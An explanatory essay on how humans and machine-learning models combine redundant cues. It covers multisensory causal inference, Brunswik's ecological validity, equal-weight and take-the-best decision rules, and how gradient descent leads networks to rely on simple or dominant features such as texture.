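The values in the last column rise and then fall, which is the pattern Landy and colleagues called for. This pattern follows from the observer's belief about how sights and sounds are produced, without a rule for rejecting outliers.

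### How well people match the model

Körding and colleagues presented brief flashes and bursts of noise at five positions, from 10 degrees left to 10 degrees right, and asked nineteen students where each had been. The four-parameter model explained 97% of the variance in 250 response frequencies. When they fitted it to half the data, it predicted the other half almost as well.

It also fitted the data better than both simpler models. A model that always combines the two signals fitted worse by an average of 311 units of log-likelihood per person, while one that never combines them fitted worse by only 25. So people in this experiment mostly kept sight and sound apart, perhaps because the sounds came through headphones. The result is overwhelming evidence that people don't always combine the signals. There is also good evidence that they sometimes do, but the effect was modest.

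The model also explains an odd result from an earlier experiment, in which people pointed to a sound and said whether it shared a source with a light. When they said it didn't, they tended to point away from the light, as if it repelled the sound. This can happen without repulsion, because noise sometimes makes a sound seem further from the light than it is, and people conclude on those trials that there are two sources.

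Later researchers have kept the general idea but disputed the details. Liu, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling noise characteristics and prior expectations in multisensory causal inference*, collected 3,000 trials from each of 15 people and found that the standard assumptions fitted poorly even when people located a single sight or sound. Noise was lowest straight ahead and grew towards the sides before levelling off, and people's expectations had a much sharper central peak than a bell curve. When the researchers extended these findings to sights and sounds together, they favoured a model in which people picked one of the two cases at random, in proportion to its probability, rather than averaging over both. Mendonça, Mandelli and Pulkki (2016), in *Modeling the Perception of Audiovisual Distance*, also found that this strategy, called probability matching, fitted best.

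The difference between averaging and probability matching matters for robustness because the same average shift can hide occasional large errors. When the flash is 20 degrees from the sound, averaging shifts the sound's perceived location by 1.3 degrees every time. Probability matching produces the same average shift, but it leaves the perceived location unchanged 93% of the time and shifts it by 18.4 degrees, almost the full gap, the other 7%.

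### When the disagreement persists

A single disagreement between two senses may be noise, but if the same disagreement recurs between signals that share a source, at least one sense is probably biased. People respond by changing how they interpret that sense, which is called recalibration. For example, after someone repeatedly hears sounds paired with flashes slightly to one side of them, they misplace sounds in that direction even without a flash.

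Hong, Badde and Landy (2021), in *Causal inference regulates audiovisual spatial recalibration via its influence on audiovisual perception*, explain why this is hard to do well. A cue can carry information about its own noise, but not about its own accuracy. A second cue can reveal that something is wrong, but not which cue is to blame. If sight has a bias $b_V$ and hearing a bias $b_A$, the average gap between them is

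$$(s+b_V)-(s+b_A)=b_V-b_A,$$

and adding the same amount to both biases leaves it unchanged.

Suppose someone's glasses shift everything they see 6 degrees to the right, and their hearing is accurate. They could make the two senses agree by shifting their vision 6 degrees to the left. They could also do it by shifting vision 1 degree to the left and hearing 5 degrees to the right, but then both senses would be 5 degrees off. Their hearing would be worse than before, and they would no longer notice a conflict that could reveal the error.

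A third cue can help a person work out which cue is biased, but only if they assume that faults are rare and arise separately. Under that assumption, if touch agrees with hearing but not with vision, vision is probably the biased cue. But touch and hearing could instead share an error that produces the same differences between cues. Three cues give only two independent differences, which are not enough to determine three biases. Without the assumption, the person needs prior knowledge, such as remembering that their glasses are new, or feedback from the world, such as reaching for something and missing.

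When cues to their own movement disagree, people and monkeys adjust their senses differently depending on whether they get feedback. Liu, Huang and Zeng (2026), in *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration*, review experiments that put vision in lasting conflict with the sense of balance. Without feedback, the two senses shifted towards each other, but with feedback about the correct answer, they shifted together towards that answer. *Feedback Modulates Audio-Visual Spatial Recalibration* describes a proposal that fits this pattern, in which learning without feedback makes the senses consistent with one another and learning with feedback aligns them with the world.

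In *Multisensory Perception of Contradictory Information in an Environment of Varying Reliability*, Nikouei Mahani, Sheybani and colleagues (2017) had people judge locations from sights and sounds that were always 4 degrees apart. Over the session, people seemed to stop combining the two and to choose the more reliable one. When the researchers added taps on the abdomen, people seemed to recalibrate instead, and their judgments moved towards the taps in two of the three conditions. It is unclear whether they were following the majority of the senses, because the sense that conflicted with the others is vision in the abstract but touch in the description of the set-up. The three-sense session also always came second, so practice may have contributed.

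### Does blame follow from causal inference?

Without feedback, one simple policy is to recalibrate the noisier sense more. This treats noise as evidence of bias, which it isn't. Hong and colleagues compared this policy with a fixed split between the senses and with a rule in which each sense shifts by a small fraction of the difference between its measurement and the person's final estimate. In the example above, that difference for hearing is 1.6 degrees when the gap is 5 degrees and 1.3 degrees when the gap is 20, so under the last rule hearing shifts less for the larger gap. A large conflict probably involves separate sources, so people can learn little from it about either sense.

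They tested the rules on six people, using flashes that were easier or harder to locate. If people recalibrated the noisier sense more, hearing should have shifted less as the flashes became harder to locate. This happened for one person. For two others hearing shifted more, and for the other three it shifted most at the middle level. Only the causal inference rule could reproduce all three patterns. This gives the rule some support, but it is also the most flexible of the three, and ordinary statistical tests showed no reliable effect of the flashes' difficulty on recalibration.

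Liu, Huang and Zeng build on such results to propose a loop in which causal inference determines which gaps between the signals count as errors, and those gaps slowly recalibrate the senses. Recalibration then makes the same physical gap seem smaller next time, so people are more willing to combine the signals. They say the evidence shows that the two processes are associated but does not yet establish that one drives the other.

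There is also evidence against a tight link. *Perceived Multisensory Common Cause Relations Shape the Ventriloquism Effect* (Kayser and Heuer, 2025) analysed data from 40 people who located a sound accompanied by a flash, said whether the two shared a source, and then located a sound alone. The flash shifted the perceived location of the first sound more when people thought the two shared a source, but its aftereffect on the second sound barely depended on that judgement. The experiment measured recalibration after a single exposure, so slower recalibration that builds up over many exposures may still follow the proposed loop.

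Repeated conflict may also change how readily people notice it. Quintero, Shams and Kamal (2022), in *Changing the Tendency to Integrate the Senses*, review a study in which people passively watched and heard flashes and noises that were simultaneous but in different places. Afterwards they combined sights and sounds more readily, and the effect was large. Exposure to matching flashes and noises had no such effect. Quintero and colleagues suggest that the brain may relax its criteria for combining signals when it keeps receiving simultaneous ones from different places. If so, a lasting fault in one sense could make people more likely to combine it with another sense despite the mismatch.

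### A network that learns to separate its inputs

A passenger in a stationary train who sees the train alongside pull away may briefly feel that their own is moving. Their eyes signal movement but their sense of balance doesn't, and the right conclusion is that the two signals have different causes. In *How multisensory neurons solve causal inference* (2021), Rideaux, Storrs and colleagues trained a small neural network, MultiNet, on a version of this problem.

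One part of the network received short sequences of moving photographs, and another received simulated signals from the balance organs. For each direction of movement, the network had to output the average of the velocities from the two inputs and the difference between them, and classify whether they came from one event or two. The average represented the passenger's own movement, and the difference represented movement of the scene. The classification was correct about 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

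Rideaux and colleagues found two main kinds of unit in the layer where the two inputs meet. Some responded most when both inputs indicated the same direction, and others when they indicated opposite directions. The balance of activity between the two kinds determined the network's decision. Monkeys have both kinds of neuron in a brain area that combines these senses, but the purpose of the second kind had been unclear because such neurons seem useless for averaging. The MultiNet results suggest that they help to detect conflict. MultiNet also gave more weight to the less noisy input, although its training target was a plain average of the true velocities.

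So a simple learned model can acquire units that detect conflict, but the researchers explicitly trained MultiNet to do this. They labelled every training example as one event or two, according to whether the difference in velocity was below the median, and included plenty of both. The result is therefore not evidence that a network trained only to give the right answer, on data where the cues nearly always agree, would learn to detect conflict.

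### What the spare cue depends on

People's robustness to a badly wrong cue depends on noticing that it conflicts with the other cues, which they can't do if those cues are wrong in the same way. If the flash and the sound in the worked example had both been displaced 20 degrees to the right, there would have been no gap between them, and a causal inference observer would have combined them with more confidence than usual.

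A person who notices a conflict still has to decide which cue to trust. Knill's observer can do this because it assumes that some figures aren't circles. The observer of Körding and colleagues needs estimates of how noisy each sense is and how often sights and sounds come from the same source. People's own estimates are imperfect. *Humans use underestimates of auditory spatial and temporal uncertainty for perceptual inference* reports that people act as if their hearing were more precise than it is, which would lead them to mistake some ordinary noise for a second source. Beliefs can also mislead them. In another study that Quintero and colleagues describe, a mirror led people to believe they were seeing and touching the same object, and they combined the two signals despite a gap that would otherwise have prevented it.

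Integrating redundant cues therefore explains only part of why human perception is robust. Integration helps with noise, but when a cue is badly wrong, people do well largely by leaving it out, which they can do because they have some idea of how each cue tends to fail. A learned model with just as many cues would also need that knowledge, and it can't learn it from training data in which the cues always agree.

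## Ecological validity and judgments from many cues

People can ignore a cue that has become unreliable only if they have some idea how well it predicts the property in their current environment. Egon Brunswik quantified this as ecological validity, the correlation between a cue and the property in a given environment. He and his collaborators measured it for several visual cues.

### The lens model

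Brunswik (1956), in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, compared perception to a lens. The distal property is the fact about the world that someone needs to know, such as how tall a tree is. It affects many cues at the eye, including the size of the tree's image and how high the image lies in the view. The observer combines these cues into a single judgment, much as a lens focuses light that has spread from a point.

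Each cue has an ecological validity and a utilization, which is how strongly it influences the judgment. The observer's achievement is the correlation between the judgment and the property. Utilization should follow validity, but it doesn't always. For example, people who looked at schematic faces took a high hairline as a sign of intelligence, although Brunswik found that even the best-established physical signs, such as height, correlated with intelligence at only about 0.10 to 0.15.

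Brunswik argued that because no single cue is dependable, perception has to accumulate cues and let one substitute for another, which he called vicarious functioning. He likened it to redundancy in Claude Shannon's theory of communication, where partly repeating a message helps the receiver recover it from a noisy channel. This is very nearly the argument from redundancy, although the noise in Shannon's channel garbles messages without systematically reversing them.

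Brunswik's main evidence was a survey of one student's day. An assistant stopped her at intervals, asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at, and then measured it. Across 93 situations, the object's real size correlated at 0.70 with the size of its image on her retina and at about 0.99 with her estimates. For objects over 10 centimetres the figures were 0.14 and 0.95, so she must have been using much more than image size. The survey doesn't show what else she used. Brunswik put off studying the cues to distance, and she could also have relied on knowing how big doors and teacups usually are. The 0.99 also makes her estimates seem more precise than they were, because the largest thing she judged was some 100,000 times the size of the smallest, and over that range a few errors by a factor of three or four barely lower the correlation.

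### The other ecological validity

This section uses "ecological validity" only in Brunswik's sense, the correlation between a cue and an object. Many psychologists now use the term to mean how well laboratory findings carry over to ordinary life. *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”* traces this usage to Martin Orne and defends both senses, arguing that the validity of the cues in an experiment determines the validity of the experiment. *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems* stresses how different the two senses are.

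Brunswik called the other concern representative design, which means sampling situations as carefully as people. Hammond (1998), in *Representative Design*, gives the underlying rule that results generalize only to the kinds of circumstances or objects that the researcher sampled. Psychologists often broke this rule. Brunswik criticized one study of whether people can judge intelligence from photographs, in which 274 judges rated only 12 children. Adding judges could not show whether other children's faces would give the same result. Similarly, a million photographs of cows taken in one valley are a small sample of places.

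### Measuring a cue in photographs

People tend to see two lines that are close together as parts of one thing. Gestalt psychologists attributed this to the way the brain organizes what it receives. Brunswik and Kamiya (1953), in *Ecological cue-validity of proximity and of other Gestalt factors*, investigated whether lines that are close together do tend to belong to the same object, which would make it useful to see them this way.

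Brunswik reports a study that found 892 pairs of neighbouring, roughly parallel lines in seven stills from a film. The researchers measured the distance between the lines in each pair and identified what had produced them. In 334 pairs, the lines were the two edges of one object, such as a tree trunk or the crown of a hat. Another 171 pairs enclosed a gap between objects, such as a dark doorway, and most of the rest were ornaments, shadows or partly covered objects. The correlation between closeness and belonging to one object was 0.34 when the only alternative was a gap, but 0.12 when all the pairs were included.

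Shadows caused most of the drop, because they often run in thin strips along the edges of objects. When shadows were the only alternative, the correlation was -0.22, so closer lines were slightly less likely to be the edges of one object. The researchers acknowledged that the film's strong artificial lighting may have exaggerated this. All of these correlations were statistically significant, but the test treated the pairs of lines as independent observations even though they came from only seven pictures.

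Another measurement in Brunswik's book depends even more on what the pictures contain. Stanford Seidner, a doctoral student, compared pairs of points in 30 photographs from one person's daily routine. Brighter points tended to be further away, with a correlation of 0.39. Without the points in the sky, the correlation was -0.06. So brightness was a cue to distance almost entirely because the sky is bright and far away, and it would be of little use indoors.

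### When the validity changes

Brunswik wrote that validities "may change from one habitat to another", so he thought perception should be flexible about which cues it uses. When a spurious correlation breaks, a cue's validity changes in this way. In the earlier example of cows and camels, the validity of grass as a sign of a cow falls to zero when the animals share a paddock and turns negative when they swap places.

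Extra noise unrelated to the property also weakens a cue's validity, but it can only move the validity toward zero. The validity changes sign only if the link between the cue and the property changes.

Brunswik describes two studies from 1933, by Holaday on perceived size and Eissler on perceived shape, in which the experimenters seem to have created a spurious cue by accident. The nearer object was always on the same side, except when people viewed the scene through a camera that swapped the two sides. With the camera, people's ability to allow for distance or slant collapsed. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 means judging by the image alone, they averaged 0.03 for size and -0.12 for shape. People judge size fairly well in ordinary photographs, so the camera itself probably didn't cause the collapse. Brunswik concluded that people had come to use left and right as cues to depth, and that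 these cues misled them when the camera swapped the sides.

Some direct evidence supports this. When Eissler showed people a shape that faced them squarely, they saw it as slightly tilted, as if still in its usual slanted position. But the illusory tilt was usually no more than 2 or 3 degrees, compared with real slants of 30 to 75 degrees in the main experiment, so it seems too small to explain the whole collapse. It also wore off quickly once the cue stopped working.

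### Three cues, one of which breaks

Suppose three cues have validities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5 in training, and are independent once the property is known. Put every cue on a scale with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If the relationships are linear, the correlation between two cues is the product of their validities, which gives 0.4 for the first cue with each of the others and 0.25 for the two weaker ones. If a judge adds up the cues with weights $w_i$, the judgment correlates with the property at

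$$\frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i\sum_j w_i w_j r_{ij}}},$$

where $v_i$ is the validity of cue $i$ and $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between cues $i$ and $j$ (which is 1 when they are the same cue).

With equal weights, the top is $0.8+0.5+0.5=1.8$. The bottom is $\sqrt{3+2(0.4+0.4+0.25)}=\sqrt{5.1}$, and the result is 0.80.

The best-fitting weights are proportional to $v_i/(1-v_i^2)$, so a cue gets more weight if it is more valid and has less unrelated variation. This gives weights of 2.22, 0.67 and 0.67, a ratio of 10 to 3 to 3. With these weights, the formula gives $(8+1.5+1.5)/\sqrt{170.5} \approx 0.84$, compared with 0.80 for the first cue alone.

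Now let the first cue become useless, so that it no longer correlates with the property or with the other cues. If the weights stay as they were, the results are

$$\frac{1.5+1.5}{\sqrt{122.5}}=0.27 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{0.5+0.5}{\sqrt{3.5}}=0.53$$

for the best-fitting and the equal weights. If the first cue reverses instead, its validity is -0.8 and its correlations with the other two cues are -0.4. The results are then

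$$\frac{-8+3}{\sqrt{74.5}}=-0.58 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{-0.8+1}{\sqrt{1.9}}=0.15.$$

The last row of the table applies the same steps to a reversal in one of the weaker cues.

| Environment | Best-fitting weights | Equal weights | First cue alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| First cue useless | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0 |
| First cue reversed | -0.58 | 0.15 | -0.80 |
| One weaker cue reversed | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.80 |

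The best-fitting weights do better than equal weights by 0.04 in training, but worse by far more than that when the first cue fails. This risk is hard to see in training, where the judgments from the two sets of weights correlate at 0.95. If the other two cues' validities stay the same, equal weights do better once the first cue's validity falls below about 0.67.

Equal weights don't protect the judge from a reversal, though, since a correlation of 0.15 is close to worthless. The two weaker cues alone would give 0.63, so someone has to remove the reversed cue to get most of the benefit of the others. A judge who knew that the first cue had reversed could restore the correlation to 0.84 by changing the sign of its weight.

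Equal weights are not always the safer choice either. If a weaker cue reverses, they do worst of the three, because they give that cue more influence. They help when the strongest cue fails, so whether to use them depends on which cue is likely to fail.

### Equal weights on real data

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) compared equal weights with regression, which estimates the best-fitting weights from a sample. The table gives the correlation between each method's predictions and the outcome, which for regression is measured on cases outside the sample.

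| What they predicted | Human judges | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, 90 students | 0.33 and 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by faculty, 111 students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

(Two groups of judges predicted the same 90 students' grades. The 0.19 is for an admissions committee and covers only 23 of the 111 students.)

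Equal weights beat the human judges every time and beat regression two times out of three. Regression can lose because it has to estimate its weights, and in a small sample it partly fits chance patterns. Dawes suggests that it needs 15 or 20 cases per cue. Regression won easily on the psychiatric data, which had 78 cases for each of 11 scores. The data on grades had only nine cases per cue. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, add that equal weights do well when the cues together predict the outcome only moderately well and when they correlate with one another. The exact weights therefore matter less when cues are redundant.

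They also point out that the original comparisons tested regression on new cases but didn't do the same for equal weights. This seems a minor problem if researchers decided the direction of each cue beforehand, as Dawes says they did, because there is then little to fit with equal weights.

Decision researchers call the underlying reason a flat maximum, meaning that changing the weights near their best values barely changes the predictions. If $X$ and $Y$ are uncorrelated, $X+2Y$ and $2X+Y$ still correlate at 0.80. But Dawes states that this holds only if every weight has the right sign. The title refers to robustness to choosing the wrong weights for good cues. A flat maximum gives no protection when a cue's sign changes, which is where the trouble starts in the worked example.

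### One good reason

Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, proposed take-the-best, a rule for deciding which of two things has more of some property. The person checks the cues one at a time, starting with the most valid, and stops at the first cue that favours one of the two. They choose that one and ignore the remaining cues, which are most of them. A cue's validity here is the share of pairs it gets right among those where it favours one of the two, so it is not quite Brunswik's correlation.

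Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues (2008), in *One-Reason Decision Making*, use homelessness in American cities as an example. Rent control, the most valid of the six cues, tends to go with more homelessness. Los Angeles has it and Chicago doesn't, so the rule correctly picks Los Angeles as the city with more homelessness. Neither Chicago nor New Orleans has it, so the rule moves on to the share of housing that is vacant and correctly picks Chicago. Between Chicago and New York, rent control wrongly points to New York. Adding up all six cues also favors New York, by five to four.

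In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested take-the-best on 20 data sets on subjects such as house prices, professors' salaries, rainfall and high-school dropout rates. The sets had 11 to 395 objects and 3 to 19 cues. The researchers fitted each method to a random half of the objects and tested it on pairs from the other half. Take-the-best looked up 2.4 cues on average, compared with 7.7 for the other methods, yet it was the most accurate on the test halves. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that equal weights came second and regression third, although regression had fitted the first halves best.

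The margins could be small. In choosing the larger of two German cities, take-the-best was right 72.2% of the time, regression 71.9% and equal weights 71.4%. The result is also not general evidence against using many cues. Gigerenzer and colleagues report that, on the same 20 problems, two methods based on probability theory used all the cues and predicted slightly better than take-the-best, the better of them by up to three percentage points. One of them, naive Bayes, did so without estimating how the cues depend on one another. So the extra cues contained useful information, and regression used it poorly.

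Gigerenzer and colleagues also describe when each rule should do well. If the best weight for each cue is larger than those of all the later cues put together, no weighted sum can beat take-the-best, because the later cues can never outweigh an earlier one. This was true of 4 of the 20 sets. Equal weights have the advantage when there are many cues, because other cues can correct for an error in one. The researchers prove that if the environment contains every possible imperfect cue, adding them all up gives the right answer for every pair. But the proof applies to a fixed set of objects and assumes that the judge knows which way each cue points.

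### Weak cues that spoil strong ones

A second cue can make people's probability judgments worse, although it never makes an estimate worse with the reliability weights that Ernst and Banks tested. *Probabilistic cue combination* (Yurovsky, Boyer and colleagues, 2013) describes a 1975 experiment by Shanteau that used two bags of poker chips. One bag held 70 white chips and 30 red, and the other held the reverse. After the experimenter drew a white chip from one of the bags, people were about 60% sure that it was the mostly white bag, though the right answer is 70%. The experimenter then drew three white chips and three red ones, which is equally likely with either bag, and people became less sure.

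This is called the dilution effect. People seem to average the strength of the two pieces of evidence when they should add it. Other experiments found the same effect in more natural settings, and with a second cue that weakly supported the first. Weighting cues equally has a similar flaw. If a cue with a validity of 0.8 is combined with an equally weighted cue with a validity of 0.2, and the two are again independent given the property, their sum has a validity of only 0.66.

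Yurovsky and colleagues looked for dilution in 24 students and 24 infants of about 11 months. A cartoon followed one shape on seven trials out of ten and another shape on four out of ten. Later the two shapes appeared together, and an eye tracker recorded whether participants looked in advance at the place where cartoons appeared. The students looked there less often after both shapes than after the stronger one alone. The infants didn't show this drop, and after both shapes they looked less often at the wrong place. The researchers suggest that infants treat any predictive cue as simply predictive, so two cues add up.

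The students may not have been making a mistake. The cartoon had followed 55% of all the shapes, so a shape it followed only 40% of the time could reasonably count as evidence that the cartoon wouldn't appear. The cartoon also never appeared after the two shapes together, and the students had five trials to notice this. The poker chip task is better evidence that adults dilute, because the second draw clearly should have made no difference.

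### New cases and new environments

Regression and take-the-best were tested on new cases from the same environment. Each of the 20 data sets was split at random into a training half and a test half, so each cue was equally valid in both halves, apart from chance differences. Gigerenzer and colleagues attribute the success of take-the-best to highly valid cues remaining so "across different subsets of the same class of objects". That is a reason to expect the rule to avoid overfitting, but the best cue may not stay valid when the environment changes. If the best cue nearly always gives an answer, take-the-best performs much like the first cue alone in the worked example, where the value in that column falls from 0.80 to -0.80.

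The rule can handle some changes. If nobody knows whether either city has rent control, it moves on to the next cue, which is the simplest form of vicarious functioning. But if rent control becomes associated with less homelessness, the rule can't correct for this, because it stops at that cue and doesn't use the ones that point the other way.

Some of the evidence comes from more than one place. Dawes describes a rule that predicts how happy couples are by subtracting how often they argue from how often they have sex. In data from Missouri, all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex, compared with 2 of the 30 happy ones. With the same equal weights, the rule correlated with happiness at 0.40 among 27 people in Oregon and at 0.81 among 28 couples in Texas. The rule worked in all three states, but there was no reason to expect the link between arguing and unhappiness to reverse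 from one state to another. Nobody tested weights fitted in one state on data from another, so the rule can't be compared with regression here.

In an experiment by Rieskamp and Otto, which Gigerenzer and colleagues describe, people played bank consultants and used six cues to choose the more creditworthy of two companies. They first made 24 choices without feedback. The experimenters then put them in one of two environments. In the first, feedback matched take-the-best about 90% of the time, and in the second, it matched a weighted sum of all the cues equally often. The first group's choices became more consistent with take-the-best, and the second group's became less so. People can therefore learn how many cues to use in a particular environment, at least when they are told the right answer after each choice.

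## Whether training makes a model use the redundant cues

The people in Rieskamp and Otto's experiment learned from feedback which cues to use, and most machine learning works similarly. A program compares the model's answer with the right one and adjusts the model to reduce the error. Once one cue has removed the error, nothing drives the model to learn another, however good it is, so training may not make a model use the redundant cues in its data.

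### Blocking

In the late 1960s, Leon Kamin showed that rats that have already learned one cue can fail to learn much about a second, redundant one. He first trained some rats to fear a noise that was always followed by a shock. He then turned on a light together with the noise, and the shock followed as before. When he later turned on the light alone, these rats showed little fear of it, although a shock had followed it every time. Rats trained only with the noise and light together feared the light much more. Kamin called this effect blocking.

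In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule that explains it. Each time an animal meets a set of cues, the strength $V_i$ of each cue changes by

$$\Delta V_i=\alpha_i\,\beta\Big(\lambda-\sum_j V_j\Big),$$

where $\lambda$ is the total strength that the outcome supports, $\alpha_i$ is how noticeable the cue is, and $\beta$ sets the speed of learning. The term in brackets is the error, and all the cues present share it. If $\lambda$ is 1 and the noise already has a strength of 1, the error is zero and the light learns nothing. If both cues start at zero and are equally noticeable, each ends at 0.5. If the noise is four times as noticeable, they end at 0.8 and 0.2. So the weaker cue loses out even when the other has no head start, which psychologists call overshadowing.

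People seem to do something similar when they learn from redundant cues. In *Who benefits from redundancy in learning noun class systems?*, Keogh and Lupyan taught 100 adults an invented language whose nouns fell into four classes, such as animals and food. Each phrase marked the class twice, with a separate word before the noun and an ending on the noun. After 128 training trials, participants heard new nouns and chose the matching picture from four. They were right 72% of the time with both markers, 68% with the separate word alone and 45% with the ending alone.

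Only 32 of the 100 participants did worse when either marker was missing, which is what we would expect from people who used both. People who learned fastest early in training benefited least from having both markers, and did better with their preferred marker alone. Keogh and Lupyan suggest that committing early to one cue can stop people from discovering another, and they compare this to overshadowing. Their evidence is correlational, and they acknowledge that people who used both markers may have treated them as one cue in two parts. But it suggests that human robustness doesn't come from a general habit of learning every available cue.

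### The same rule in a model

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight in whichever direction reduces the error. The simplest case is a model that adds up two cues,

$$f=w_1x_1+w_2x_2,$$

and should output $y$, which is 1 for a cow and -1 for a camel. Let both cues be perfect, but let the first give a signal three times as strong, so that $x_1=3y$ and $x_2=y$. With squared error, each step changes the weights by

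$$\Delta w_i=\eta\,(y-f)\,x_i,$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. This is Rescorla and Wagner's rule again, with the square of a cue's strength determining how noticeable it is.

If both weights start at zero, they grow in a ratio of 3 to 1 until $3w_1+w_2=1$. Learning stops there, at weights of 0.3 and 0.1, because the error is zero. The strong cue then supplies $0.3\times3=0.9$ of the output and the weak one 0.1. Any other weights with $3w_1+w_2=1$ would fit the data equally well, including ones that ignore the strong cue.

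The split would be sensible if the only danger were noise. If both signals later had the same amount of added noise, 0.9 and 0.1 would be exactly the reliability weights from the experiments on sight and touch. But if the strong cue reverses, the output for a cow is $-0.9+0.1=-0.8$, so the model is confidently wrong even though the weak cue is still perfect. If the strong cue is missing, the output is 0.1, which has the right sign but leaves little margin for noise. A model trained on the weak cue alone would output 1 in both cases.

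### Gradient starvation

Classifiers usually learn from a different measure of error, cross-entropy, which never reaches zero. Each example's influence on learning is then proportional to $1/(1+e^{yf})$. This factor is 0.5 when the output is 0 but about 0.007 when the output is correct and confident, with a value of 5, so learning from that example has slowed about 75-fold.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this problem, in a setting where the most frequent features slowed the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) developed the idea in *Gradient Starvation*, where they trained a network to separate two curved groups of points on a plane. When a narrow gap between the groups allowed a straight line to separate them, the network used only the points' horizontal position. When a slight shift closed the gap,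 a straight line could no longer separate the groups without error, and the network also learned to use vertical position. With the gap open, neither longer training nor several standard methods of discouraging overfitting got the network to use both.

They define starvation by what happens to one feature when another becomes stronger. If $s_i^2$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $z_j^*$ is the trained network's response to feature $j$, then $i$ starves $j$ when

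$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)}<0.$$

They prove that this happens in a simplified network with two features of unequal strength, where learning one affects learning the other. Their remedy, spectral decoupling, penalizes large outputs instead of large weights. This limits how much the network can amplify the strong feature and lets it learn more of the weaker one.

Penalizing large outputs doesn't rebalance two cues that always move together. In this theory, features are independent directions in the data, so the two cues count as a single feature. In the cow and camel example, the penalty would shrink both weights but leave the ratio between them at 3 to 1. Pezeshki and colleagues also point out that starvation can be useful, because neglecting weaker features helps to prevent overfitting if the dominant feature stays the same when the model is used.

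### Simplicity bias

In a network that can learn complicated rules, a cue can also have an advantage because the rule for using it is simple. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built data sets in which several cues each predicted the label perfectly. One threshold on the simple cue separated the two classes. Along the complex cues, the classes alternated in five or seven bands, so a network needed several thresholds.

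To find out which cues a network used, the researchers shuffled a cue's values across examples, which broke its link to the label. One test had one simple cue and 249 complex ones. Shuffling the simple cue reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 249 complex cues made no difference. Yet when the researchers left out the simple cue, networks trained on the same amount of data learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy.

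They found the same with pictures of a handwritten digit above a small photograph. Zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them told cars from trucks 95.4% of the time when trained on the photographs alone.

A redundant cue could even make networks worse without any distribution shift. When the simple cue was noisy and could give at most 95% accuracy, the networks still used only that cue and scored about 95%. Without it they would have scored 100%. (Combining several networks didn't fix this, and the next section returns to ensembles that learn different cues.)

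This is strong evidence that training can produce a model that ignores any number of good cues, but these cues were artificial, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the effect is common elsewhere. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) notes that earlier demonstrations used artificial data because nobody had a rigorous general definition of a feature. The paper gives one for networks with a single hidden layer and shows that these networks have the bias.

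### Many copies of one cue

Later work found that networks often do learn the complex cue, but their last layer makes little use of it. Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues (2022), in *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, suggest this is because networks store many copies of simple cues. They trained a network to tell handwritten ones from fives, with the ones mostly in reds and the fives mostly in greens. Of the 32 units just before the output, 26 closely tracked colour and only 4 tracked shape, although shape predicted the label better. The network scored 99.9% on similar images but 59.1% when the colours were random, where guessing would give 50%.

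Copying a cue gives it more influence because of how the last layer learns. With enough training, gradient descent tends towards the smallest weights that classify every example with a given margin. Addepalli and colleagues consider a simple distribution in which one cue appears in $d$ units and an equally good cue appears in one. They show that every unit gets the same weight, $2/(d+1)$, so the copied cue has $d$ times as much influence as the other. If colour had 26 copies and an equally good cue had 4, colour would have 87% of the total weight.

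So a network can contain plenty of redundancy that doesn't help when conditions change. The 26 colour units can make up for noise in one another, but they all fail when the colours change. This is the problem raised earlier of measuring one cue in several ways.

Addepalli and colleagues retrained the last layer with an added requirement that a second network be able to reconstruct all the units' activity from the output. The reconstruction is poor when the output carries almost no information about shape. Accuracy on random colours rose from 59.1% to 64.9%, so most of the problem remained.

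Finding a cue inside a network doesn't show that the network uses it. In *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, Shu (2026) edited the background texture in bird photographs and found recognizable traces of the edit in four separate blocks of units. Further experiments on image classifiers showed that units could reinforce or cancel each other's effects on the answer. In one network, weakening a group of units made the background matter more for one choice between classes and less for another.

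### Texture and shape

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known test of which cues image classifiers use. The researchers used software that repaints one picture in the style of another to make cue conflicts, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, then sorted 1,280 of these images into 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used network, did so 22.1% of the time, and the other three networks did so between 17% and 43% of the time.

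The researchers suspected that networks relied on texture because of their training data. Networks limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right class among their top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet photographs. If such small details are nearly enough, a network has little error left from which to learn overall shape. To test this, the researchers repainted every training photograph in the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose shape over texture 81% of the time. It also withstood most kinds of distortion, though not blur, better than one trained on the original photographs.

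The new network had largely replaced one cue with another, and it was less accurate on ordinary photographs. Its top-five accuracy on them was 82.6%, compared with 92.9% for the original. A network trained on both sets of pictures and then fine-tuned on the ordinary ones reached 93.3%.

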